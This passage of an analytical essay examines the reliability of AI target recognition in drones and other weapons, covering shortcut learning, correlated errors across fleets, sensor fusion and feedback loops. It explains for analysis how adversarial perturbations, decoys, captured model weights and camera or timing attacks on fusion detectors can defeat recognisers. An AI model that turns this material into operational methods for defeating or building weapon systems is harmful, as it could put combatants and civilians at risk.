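Hiding the outer ground raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so that ground was causing some of the errors there. But the shortcut explains only part of the failure, because a network whose images never included the outer ground still lost 64 points when the scene changed. Those images still showed some ground, since the typical vehicle filled a box 45 pixels wide and Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide. The vehicles' own echoes may also have changed. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* warns that these echoes vary with imaging conditions.

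Shortcuts can also cause training data for one vehicle to affect how well a network recognizes another. When Shaya trained a network only on radar images from 15 degrees, it identified 22.4 percent of the vehicles in images from 60 degrees. He then added 60-degree training images for 30 of the 40 vehicle types and left the training images of the other ten unchanged. Accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0 percent, and the network assigned 89.5 percent of their images to one of the 30 types. It made these errors with confidence and did not flag the images as unfamiliar. Shaya suggests that the network had come to treat the general look of a steep radar image as evidence for the types it had been trained on from that angle.

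These results bear directly on interactive complexity. The ground has no functional connection to the type of vehicle standing on it, just as the cargo of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* had none to its engines. But the ground and the vehicle are close together in the image, and training links them without anyone planning it. An engineer who adds images to improve the recognition of 30 vehicles has no obvious reason to expect that recognition of ten others will get worse. Once the wrong label leaves the network, however, the rest of the weapon may handle it predictably.

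### Inputs that an opponent chooses

Average error is a poor guide to how a system will perform when an opponent can choose its inputs. The opponent needs only one disguise that works, even one that would almost never occur by chance.

US Marines demonstrated this problem in a trial of a detector from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the episode from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach and touch the robot that carried it, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

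The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official who had managed Squad X. The accounts do not give the date of the trial, but it probably took place in the late 2010s, since DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test of the programme with Marines in California. The trial was small, with fewer than eight independent attempts because some of the Marines moved in pairs. Even in eight independent attempts, a detector that caught 30 percent of such approaches would miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, but it does show how quickly people who have watched a detector at work can find inputs that its trainers left out.

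Camouflage works differently against a network than against a human lookout. A network can detect a camouflaged vehicle but misidentify its type. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) collected 303 photographs of military vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which conceals a vehicle at several wavelengths. Most were close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling the types apart, because the camouflage covered the details that distinguish them.

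An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often through changes too small for a person to notice. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.0002. If every pixel changes by 0.02 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If an attacker knows the weights and chooses the direction of each change, the effects add up to 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. That would reduce the tank score of 4.0 in the earlier softmax example to the truck's score of 2.0. A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one for small enough changes.

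To fool a vision system on a battlefield, an attacker has to paint or print a pattern that works from different distances and directions. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) cites a study in which a few small stickers caused vision systems to ignore stop signs. It also describes a fictional military case in which insurgents steal a targeting system's code and paint patterns on vehicle roofs, so that the system overlooks their convoy and flags school buses as enemy vehicles. Stealing the code is the hard part, but an army that recovers an intact drone, as Ukrainian forces have done with the V2U, may be able to copy its weights and look for such patterns.

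A decoy gives a worthless object the features that a recogniser uses to identify a target. Making one requires no access to the model's weights. Decoys also work against rule-based recognisers, since a dummy tank with the right length and outline will match a stored template. The wrecked tanks in Ukraine had the same effect on Maven, although nobody had put them there as decoys.

### Written limits and limits found by testing

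Hand-written rules also fail when their assumptions do not hold. A detector that flags anything at least 5 degrees hotter than its surroundings will miss a tank that has cooled to ground temperature and flag a rock heated by the sun. But an engineer can predict both errors by reading the rule, and can tell the crew at what times of day to expect them. With a neural network, engineers have to find such limits by testing.

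The number of tests grows quickly because conditions combine. With 5 kinds of weather, 5 terrains, 4 viewing angles, 3 sensors and 6 states of the vehicle, such as muddy or missing a turret, 23 conditions produce 1,800 combinations. At 50 images each, one type of vehicle requires 90,000 labelled images. Testing each condition separately would require far fewer images, but a network that handles snow and a missing turret separately may still fail when they occur together. Existing image collections often lack even the single conditions. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on detecting drones, notes that many cover too little bad weather and too few seasons.

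Machine learning differs from written rules only in degree in this respect. A written rule specifies what the program measures, but not everything that must be true of the world for the measurement to be useful. The recognition methods that relied on the clutter in MSTAR images in 2004 and 2005 predate modern deep networks, and engineers found the fault by comparing results on different data rather than by reading code. Templates built from real images can also contain accidental features of those images.

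Engineers can also write down some of a network's limits. The aircraft always records the radar's viewing angle separately from the image, so Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the nearest one in the training data for each candidate type, and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This adds a rule that anyone can read and leaves the network unchanged. A similar rule would not work for a target that is muddy or has lost its turret, because the aircraft has no separate record of those conditions.

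### Broader data and larger models

Much of this evidence comes from small or narrow datasets, and several recent results support the view that broader data and larger models will close the gap. Among the public detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested, the larger ones generally did better on the unfamiliar footage.

Stein and colleagues improved recognition of camouflaged vehicles by using image generators to add camouflage to their training photographs, of which they had only 24 for each of 15 vehicle types. When they tested the detectors on real camouflaged vehicles, mean average precision (the average of the scores for the different vehicle types) rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 points for netting. Fang, Jeon and colleagues used generated aerial images to adapt vehicle detectors to new regions, and report gains of 4 to 23 percent over training on the original region alone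 (*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, 2025).

The gains are largest where someone has already identified the shift. For multi-spectral camouflage, which is rare in the collections used to train image generators, Stein and colleagues gained only 4.4 points, and only after adjusting a generator with 14 pairs of images. Broader data can also make detectors worse in some settings. When Liezenga and colleagues trained the detectors further on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, scores rose on aerial views but fell on ground views. They conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

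More pretraining did not remove the shortcut in radar either. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a model that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two did about equally well on whole images from familiar scenes. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than the other network, so it had learned more from the ground. In new scenes it scored only 16.8 percent. Shaya used a single training recipe, and the collection's official benchmark ranks the two networks in the opposite order, but both score below 20 percent in new scenes on that benchmark too.

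Maven is the clearest case of a deployed system recovering from such errors. The US military collected new satellite images, including some of the column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Detection scores then began to rise. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes overnight retraining, with Microsoft and Amazon as suppliers. The wider effort took longer, and Bloomberg counts more than 50 rounds of improvement to the Maven platform in ten months. The recovery also depended on analysts who could see that the answers were wrong. When a drone attacks after losing its communications link, nobody can catch such an error before the strike.

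How much variety a network must handle also depends on where the weapon operates. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground. Results at sea have been mixed. According to Manson, the US began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its algorithms can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But on a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

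## The same model in many weapons

A trained model is a file of numbers that a manufacturer can copy onto as many weapons as it likes. According to *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, the American company Auterion is to equip 50,000 Ukrainian drones with its AI guidance under a $100 million contract. Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026) reports that a joint factory in Germany has begun making more than 5,000 long-range strike drones. If a whole fleet runs one network, a scene that misleads one drone can mislead every other that encounters it. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several seemingly independent parts fail together. Perrow lists common-mode connections among his eight features of complex systems.

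### Copies of one network

A network with fixed weights normally computes the same output for the same input. Two drones never record exactly the same image, so the network may give them different outputs in a borderline case. But snow or an unfamiliar vehicle changes the image in much the same way for every camera pointed at it.

Scharre defines an autonomous weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, range and speed, and on how long the correction takes. The aggregate damage potential covers all weapons of one type in operation at the same time, because a software flaw in one is probably present in all. A Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radars, is destroyed when it attacks, so it can hit at most one wrong target, but a thousand Harpies with the same flaw could hit a thousand. Scharre contrasts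 this with people, who "tend to be idiosyncratic", and considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake.

Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 2 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, the expected number of errors is 2, and the chance of 10 or more is about 3 in 100,000. If all 100 run the same model on the same kind of scene and always err together, there is a 98 percent chance of no errors and a 2 percent chance that all 100 attack the wrong target. The expected number of errors is still 2, but the worst case is far more likely.

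Most real fleets would fall between these extremes. If the errors of any two weapons have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors among *n* weapons, each with error probability *p*, is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

A related formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ), gives the number of independent weapons whose error rate would vary as much as that of *n* weapons with correlated errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) applies it to groups of AI models that vote on an answer.

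| Correlation ρ | Expected errors among 100 weapons | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.0 | 1 |

The weapons' errors can be correlated even if their software differs. Suppose it snows on one day in ten, and each weapon errs 20 percent of the time in snow and never otherwise. The average error rate is still 2 percent. But even if the weapons err independently on a given snowy day, the chance of 10 or more errors on a random day is now about 10 percent, because snow affects all the weapons at once. The result would be the same if 100 different networks did equally badly in snow.

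Shared errors also undermine plans that rely on sending many weapons. If each drone has a 20 percent chance of failing to recognise a tank, a commander who sends five might expect all of them to fail only about 3 times in 10,000. But if they run the same network and see the same camouflage, the chance that all five fail could be close to 20 percent.

The worst case requires many weapons to act before anyone notices the problem. An army that launches ten drones and checks the results before launching more risks ten wrong attacks, not 100. The risk also depends on who picks the target. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration in which an Auterion operator marked five points on a tank and five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves. Because the operator had already chosen the tank, a shared recognition error could not have made the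 drones select the wrong vehicle, though a shared tracking fault could still have made them all miss.

### Independently written programs

Copies of rule-based software also fail together, so a whole fleet can share a fault without machine learning. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem.

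Engineers have long tried to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system follows the majority. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with a simplified missile-defence problem. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

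They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

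Some of the students had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which a program can do by checking the angle at one of them. More than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

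The experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify the assumption for extremely reliable systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion runs, which is too rare to check by testing.

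### Different networks, similar errors

Like the students' programs, networks from different developers may be given the same task and similar material to learn from. Ukraine's collection of 5 million labelled battlefield frames is open to many defence companies. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage to train AI for drones. If such a collection contains few tanks in snow, every network trained mainly on it may be poor at recognising them.

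Two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right, so researchers need a measure that allows for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use error consistency:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two networks are each right 90 percent of the time, *c*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If both are wrong on 6 percent of the images, *c*ₒ is 0.92 and κ is 0.56. A κ of 0 means their errors coincide as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they always err on the same images.

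Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on deliberately difficult images, including some that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these images, κ averaged 0.33 between people, compared with 0.71 between two networks of different designs. On line drawings, the highest κ between networks was 0.79, also for two different designs. All the networks were older models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

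These results support Scharre's contrast between people and machines, but only as a difference of degree. For equally accurate observers, κ equals the correlation between their errors, so by the formula, 100 people with a κ of 0.33 are equivalent to about three independent observers. This applies only if they are all looking at the same picture, which soldiers rarely do. κ also measures only whether both observers are wrong, while Scharre is concerned with people making the same mistake. Two people who misidentify an object may name different things.

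Changing the training method may not make models' errors much more diverse. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that a network trained with labels and one trained without them erred on the same images as consistently as two networks from the same group. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) varied the labels and the main body of the network, and the classifiers still made similar judgements. Exact values for error consistency require caution, because *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that published comparisons between models and people often have wide margins of error.

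Recent work on larger models also finds correlated errors. Bugaud tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures and found an average correlation of 0.67 within families of related models and 0.53 between families. Results vary more on text-only tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 among five models doing calculations, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average of 0.77 among three models making forecasts, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average of 0.24 among models that judge other models' answers. None of these systems is a drone's recogniser, so the figures indicate only a plausible range for weapons.

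*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

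A hidden connection of this kind is worse for a weapon's designers than an obvious one. They know that two copies of a program share its faults, but they may buy recognisers from two suppliers and treat them as independent without knowing that both started from the same public model or the same images. Knight and Leveson could trace a shared fault to a line of code, but two networks may share a fault because neither supplier thought to collect certain images.

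An opponent can exploit this similarity. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another trained on different examples. An army that captures one drone might therefore design a pattern that works against the rest of the enemy's fleet and, less reliably, against other models. The 2 percent in the earlier calculation would then no longer apply, because the opponent would choose when the weapons encounter the misleading scene.

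Some evidence suggests that recent vision models are more diverse. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models on six kinds of artificial distortion unlikely to appear in their training data. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, and different models had different weaknesses. A large BEiT model was right 12 percent of the time when geometric shapes covered the image and 44 percent when small stickers did. A large vision transformer scored 64 percent with the shapes and 25 percent with the stickers. A designer could use these results to choose models that compensate for each other's weaknesses, at least for the distortions tested.

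### Mixing models and sensors

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) recommends building AI systems from ensembles of diverse models, so that a critical error in one does less harm. He does not estimate how much less, but the measured correlations allow a rough calculation.

Suppose a weapon attacks only if two networks both identify a target, and each wrongly does so 2 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.04 percent of the time, a fiftyfold improvement. If their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong at a rate of *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate of each network. For correlations of 0.24 to 0.77, this is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, so the second network reduces wrong attacks by a factor of between about 1.3 and 4. The weapon also attacks fewer real targets, because either network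 can block an attack.

Requiring agreement works best when a system can respond safely to disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. A drone can break off an attack, but a system defending a ship against an incoming missile may have no safe default.

Majority voting among models improves accuracy less than one would expect from the number of models. Bugaud estimates that his 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. Weighted voting was right 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for the best single model. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model was usually right but the majority outvoted it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model,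 although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *Diversity Matters* (2026) identifies shared training data as one reason weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

The easiest way to create a second model is to repeat the training with different random starting values, but this adds little diversity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that a second judge made this way added only 0.11 to the effective number of judges. A different type of model may help more. According to *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), standard classifiers make errors similar to one another's, while image generators used as classifiers make errors more like people's. But such generators are generally far too large to run on a small drone's computer.

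Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing *N* versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, and that AI-written code has made new experiments affordable. Running several versions still takes more computing power than running one. If a drone's chip can run one network on 30 frames per second, it can run three similar networks on only about 10. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone then travels 2.8 metres between decisions instead of 0.9. The designers could use three smaller networks to maintain the frame rate, but each would probably be less accurate. A faster chip would cost more and use more power.

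Different networks can share causes of error, some of which can be removed by using different sensors. Paint that hides a tank from an ordinary camera may leave its heat visible to a thermal one, and radar works at night. But a second sensor adds weight and needs its own training data. Heavy snowfall or multi-spectral camouflage can also hide a tank from both ordinary and thermal cameras.

An army could also put different models in different weapons. This takes no extra computing power on board and limits how many weapons fail together, but the army has to manage several versions, and no single weapon becomes more accurate. If half of 100 weapons run one model and half run another, and the two models err independently, the chance that all 100 err drops from 2 percent to 0.04 percent, but the chance that at least 50 err rises from 2 percent to almost 4 percent.

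A human reviewer may be the most independent check. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of people and networks overlapped little more than chance would predict on two of their three sets of altered images. In newer tests by Li and colleagues, κ between people and models was still below about 0.45. A person would therefore catch many errors that a second network would repeat, but only while the weapon's communications link is working.

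## Entanglement and hidden feedback loops in the sensing pipeline

A weapon with a camera and a radar works better in snow or darkness than one with only a camera, but it has to combine the two readings, so a change to one sensor can alter how much the weapon relies on the other. Over a longer period, the weapon's own actions can alter the data that engineers use to train its successor.

The best-known account of these effects comes from commercial software. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues from experience at Google that machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. The paper reports no experiments. It also does not discuss weapons, so applying its categories to them is an inference, and the examples that follow are hypothetical.

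### Changing anything changes everything

Software engineers divide a program into modules with strict boundaries so that they can rewrite one without disturbing the rest. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning erodes these boundaries, because people use it precisely where they cannot specify the desired behaviour without relying on data. The result is entanglement, which means that changing one of a trained model's inputs, its settings or the parts upstream of it changes the effect of all the others.

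If the values of *x*₁ start to follow a different pattern in a model with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, retraining the model may change the weights on all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a training setting or the choice of examples. The paper's slogan for this is "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

A weapon's recogniser might take a thermal image and the distance to the object as inputs. If engineers fit a more precise rangefinder and retrain the recogniser, it may come to rely more on the object's size and less on its heat. The thermal camera's readings would then have less influence on the result, even though the camera itself had not changed. Many changes have negligible effects elsewhere in the system, but engineers cannot assume that a change will affect only the part they changed.

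Entanglement can make an improvement harmful. In the earlier example, a weapon attacks only if two networks agree, and each network is wrong 2 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong at once about 0.4 percent of the time. Engineers then retrain one network on the other's images, which lowers its error rate to 1.5 percent but raises the correlation to 0.8. Both are now wrong at once about 1.4 percent of the time, so wrong attacks are about three times as common.

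Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured such an effect in a vision system for cars. One network compared images from two cameras to estimate how far away each point was, and other networks used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the first network with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. The average precision of one type of detector still fell, from 39.9 to 38.8 percent for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 percent for pedestrians.

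The two losses probably had different causes. The new network was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, so that detector should have benefited, but it had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, switching to the new network raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2 percent. Engineers can explain such interactions, at least in a system with three networks, but they could not have predicted these from the first network's average error.

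A correction cascade is a chain of models in which each corrects the errors of the one before. Teams usually start one as a shortcut. A team has a recogniser that works in the desert and needs one for snow, so it trains a small second model to adjust the first one's scores. Suppose the desert recogniser scores everything in snow 0.2 too low, and the second model adds 0.2. If another team later fixes the recogniser, the second model still adds 0.2, and a snow-covered truck that deserves a score of 0.4 gets 0.6. Sculley and colleagues warn that a cascade can reach a deadlock in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse. They recommend giving the original model the information it needs to tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

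Undeclared consumers are programs that rely on a model's output without the model's developers knowing. A drone's recogniser might publish its confidence score on the onboard network, where another team's program uses it to decide when the camera should zoom in. If the recogniser's developers rescale the score, the camera zooms at different moments, and the recogniser receives different images.

Sculley and colleagues call this "hidden tight coupling", but they mean a dependency between programs. In Perrow's terms, an undeclared consumer adds interactive complexity, because it is a connection nobody planned. Hand-written software can have undeclared consumers too, but programmers have tools that trace dependencies in code. Similar tools for data are much less common. A small drone runs far fewer programs than Google does, so its engineers have a better chance of listing every connection.

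### Two sensors and one threshold

Sensor fusion means combining the readings of several sensors into one result. Consider a weapon that fires when a combined score exceeds 0.5:

score = 0.6 × infrared + 0.4 × radar

A decoy with a small heater reads 0.5 on the infrared camera and 0.3 on the radar. Its score is 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, and the weapon ignores it. The army then fits a better infrared camera, which picks up fainter heat and reads 0.2 higher. The decoy's score becomes 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and the weapon fires.

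The fault arises because somebody chose the threshold for the old camera, and it does not suit the new one. No part has failed. The new camera is better than the old one, the radar is unchanged, and the system computes the formula correctly. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which thresholds that people set by hand may become invalid when someone updates a model.

This example involves no learning, since an engineer could have written the formula. The engineer can work out from it what the new camera will change before fitting it. A rise of 0.2 in the infrared reading adds 0.12 to the score, so the weapon may now fire on any object that used to score between 0.38 and 0.50. If the new camera reads 0.2 higher for everything, raising the threshold to 0.62 solves the problem.

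Training makes the consequences of changing a sensor harder to work out. If engineers retrain the formula on images from the better camera, the weights might become 0.8 for infrared and 0.2 for radar. A tank under a thermal net that reads 0.3 on infrared and 0.9 on radar would then score 0.42, down from 0.54 with the old weights. The weapon no longer detects the tank because the radar counts half as much, although nobody changed the radar. In a deep network, each sensor's influence also varies from one image to the next, so there is no fixed pair of weights to compare.

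### Corrupting one sensor out of several

Designers often add sensors as a safeguard, assuming that a working sensor will make up for a faulty one. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows that training does not guarantee this even for a simple weighted sum. Suppose two sensors both measure a vehicle's length, and the model adds a share *g* of the first measurement to a share 1 − *g* of the second. While both sensors work, every value of *g* gives the right answer, so a test with clean data cannot distinguish between models with different values. But if the second sensor reads 2 metres too long, the result is off by 1 metre when *g* is 0.5 and by 1.8 metres when *g* is 0.1.

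Several teams have tested this with self-driving car detectors that combine cameras with radar or lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Kim and Ghosh added random noise to one sensor at a time. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, left the lidar data intact and altered the camera images with adversarial patches, patterns designed to mislead a network. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed either the camera or the radar. The scores below all run from 0 to 1 but come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

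| Test | Sensor disturbed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghosh, easily visible cars | Camera or lidar, whichever did more harm | 0.764 | 0.474 |
| Cheng and colleagues, one chosen object | Camera, patch on the object | 0.728 | 0.156 |
| Cheng and colleagues, two sensitive models | Camera, patch in the background | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| Zhou and colleagues, one detector | Camera, heavy blur | 0.473 | 0.353 |
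| Zhou and colleagues, same detector | Radar, distance errors of 200 percent | 0.575 | 0.530 |

Corrupting one sensor can thus defeat a detector even when another sensor still works, but the effect depends heavily on which sensor is corrupted. Zhou and colleagues found that blurring the camera lowered the detector's score by 25 percent, while severe radar errors lowered it by only 8 percent. They explain that detectors of this type use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar readings that match. The radar can refine an object's position but is unlikely to recover an object that the camera missed.

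The camera result may understate the danger, because the researchers altered only the images from the front camera. Six kinds of heavy blur all left the score between 0.353 and 0.358, so the detector may have lost nearly everything ahead of the car and kept only what the other cameras recorded.

Cheng and colleagues' results are more surprising, because the camera is normally the less important sensor in the detectors they tested. In two of the six fusion models, a patch on a road or wall hid nearby objects, although the lidar still measured them correctly. The road, like the ground in the radar images, is an example of Perrow's proximity.

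Sensors can also mislead a detector when every reading is genuine. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) paired camera images with lidar scans from slightly different moments. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced the average precision of car detection by up to 88.5 percent. Tracking depended more on the camera, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73 percent. These delays were deliberate, but the paper cites earlier work in which small accidental delays also caused substantial losses.

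The timing results matter most for Perrow's theory. An engineer who inspected the camera and the lidar separately would find nothing wrong with either, because the fault exists only in the timing between them. It affects detection through one sensor and tracking through the other. Knowing that a system "uses both camera and lidar" isn't enough to tell which sensor each task depends on.

Training can reduce this dependence. When Kim and Ghosh trained their detector with one sensor corrupted at a time, its worst score with a noisy sensor rose from 0.474 to 0.717, and its score on clean data hardly changed. But for cars that were harder to see, the score on clean data fell from 0.727 to 0.671. The test also used the same kind of noise as the training, which an army cannot count on in war.

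More recent designs try to estimate each sensor's reliability while the system runs. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses reliability scores to weight each sensor's contribution. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses for each object whether to rely on the camera, the lidar or both. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module for missing or corrupted data and reports much better results than earlier methods. These designs make a faulty sensor less harmful, but they add a reliability estimator that can itself be wrong.

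All these detectors were designed for road traffic, and none of the tests involved a weapon. But researchers also study learned fusion for military targets. *FDCT* (2025), for example, combines visible images with two infrared bands to classify military vehicles, civilian vehicles and ships.

### How past searches shape the next model

A network with fixed weights does not learn during a mission, but its outputs can still influence what its successor learns. A hidden feedback loop is an unplanned path by which a system's outputs alter its own later inputs or training data. Sculley and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for two systems that influence each other through the outside world. They call it a direct feedback loop when a model influences the selection of its own training data.

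Drones record only the places they fly over. If commanders send them where earlier drones found targets, the records increasingly come from those places, whether or not most of the targets are there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem in software that sends police to areas where earlier patrols recorded crimes.

They modelled it as an urn with balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Each day, someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

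The same rules can apply to drones searching a northern and a southern sector with the same number of vehicles. The urn starts with one ball for each sector, so the first flight is equally likely to go either way. If it goes north and finds a vehicle, the urn then holds two northern balls and one southern, and the next flight goes north with a probability of two thirds. After a second find in the north, the probability is three quarters. The share of flights going north eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. From this starting point, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, even though both sectors have the same number of vehicles.

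If the sectors differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. In the next example, a flight finds a vehicle 20 percent of the time in the north and 40 percent in the south. Each sector starts with five records, and commanders divide 100 flights a week in proportion to the records. The numbers are averages.

| Week | Flights north | Flights south | Found north | Found south | Total records north | Total records south |
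|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 7.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 31 | 69 | 6.2 | 27.6 | 28.7 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 27 | 73 | 5.4 | 29.2 | 34.1 | 106.8 |

The south yields twice as many vehicles per flight, so a proportional division would give it 67 percent of the flights. The feedback loop pushes its share past that level in the third week and to more than 90 percent after a year.

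Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of patrols sent to the area where they find more crime eventually approaches 100 percent, however small the difference between areas. If patrols find crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in another, they all end up in the second. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the two areas started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Based on estimated crime rates, 56.7 percent of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the simulation sent all of them there. Including reports from residents, which do not depend on where the police are, reduced the error but did not remove it.

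The remedy is to correct for how often each place was searched. Ensign and colleagues discard a discovered incident more often if it comes from a frequently visited area, which brings the simulated patrols close to the correct division. An army could also divide finds by flights. In week 3 of the example, this gives 0.2 for the north (6.2 / 31) and 0.4 for the south (27.6 / 69), which are the true rates.

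This correction assumes that drones recognise vehicles equally well in both sectors. A trained recogniser may not, particularly if most of its training images come from the south and it has learned to use southern terrain as a cue for vehicles. It would then miss more vehicles in the north, and the low number of finds would seem to justify searching there even less. A rule-based recogniser could also send drones to the wrong places, but the resulting images would not change its rules.

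### Strikes that become labels

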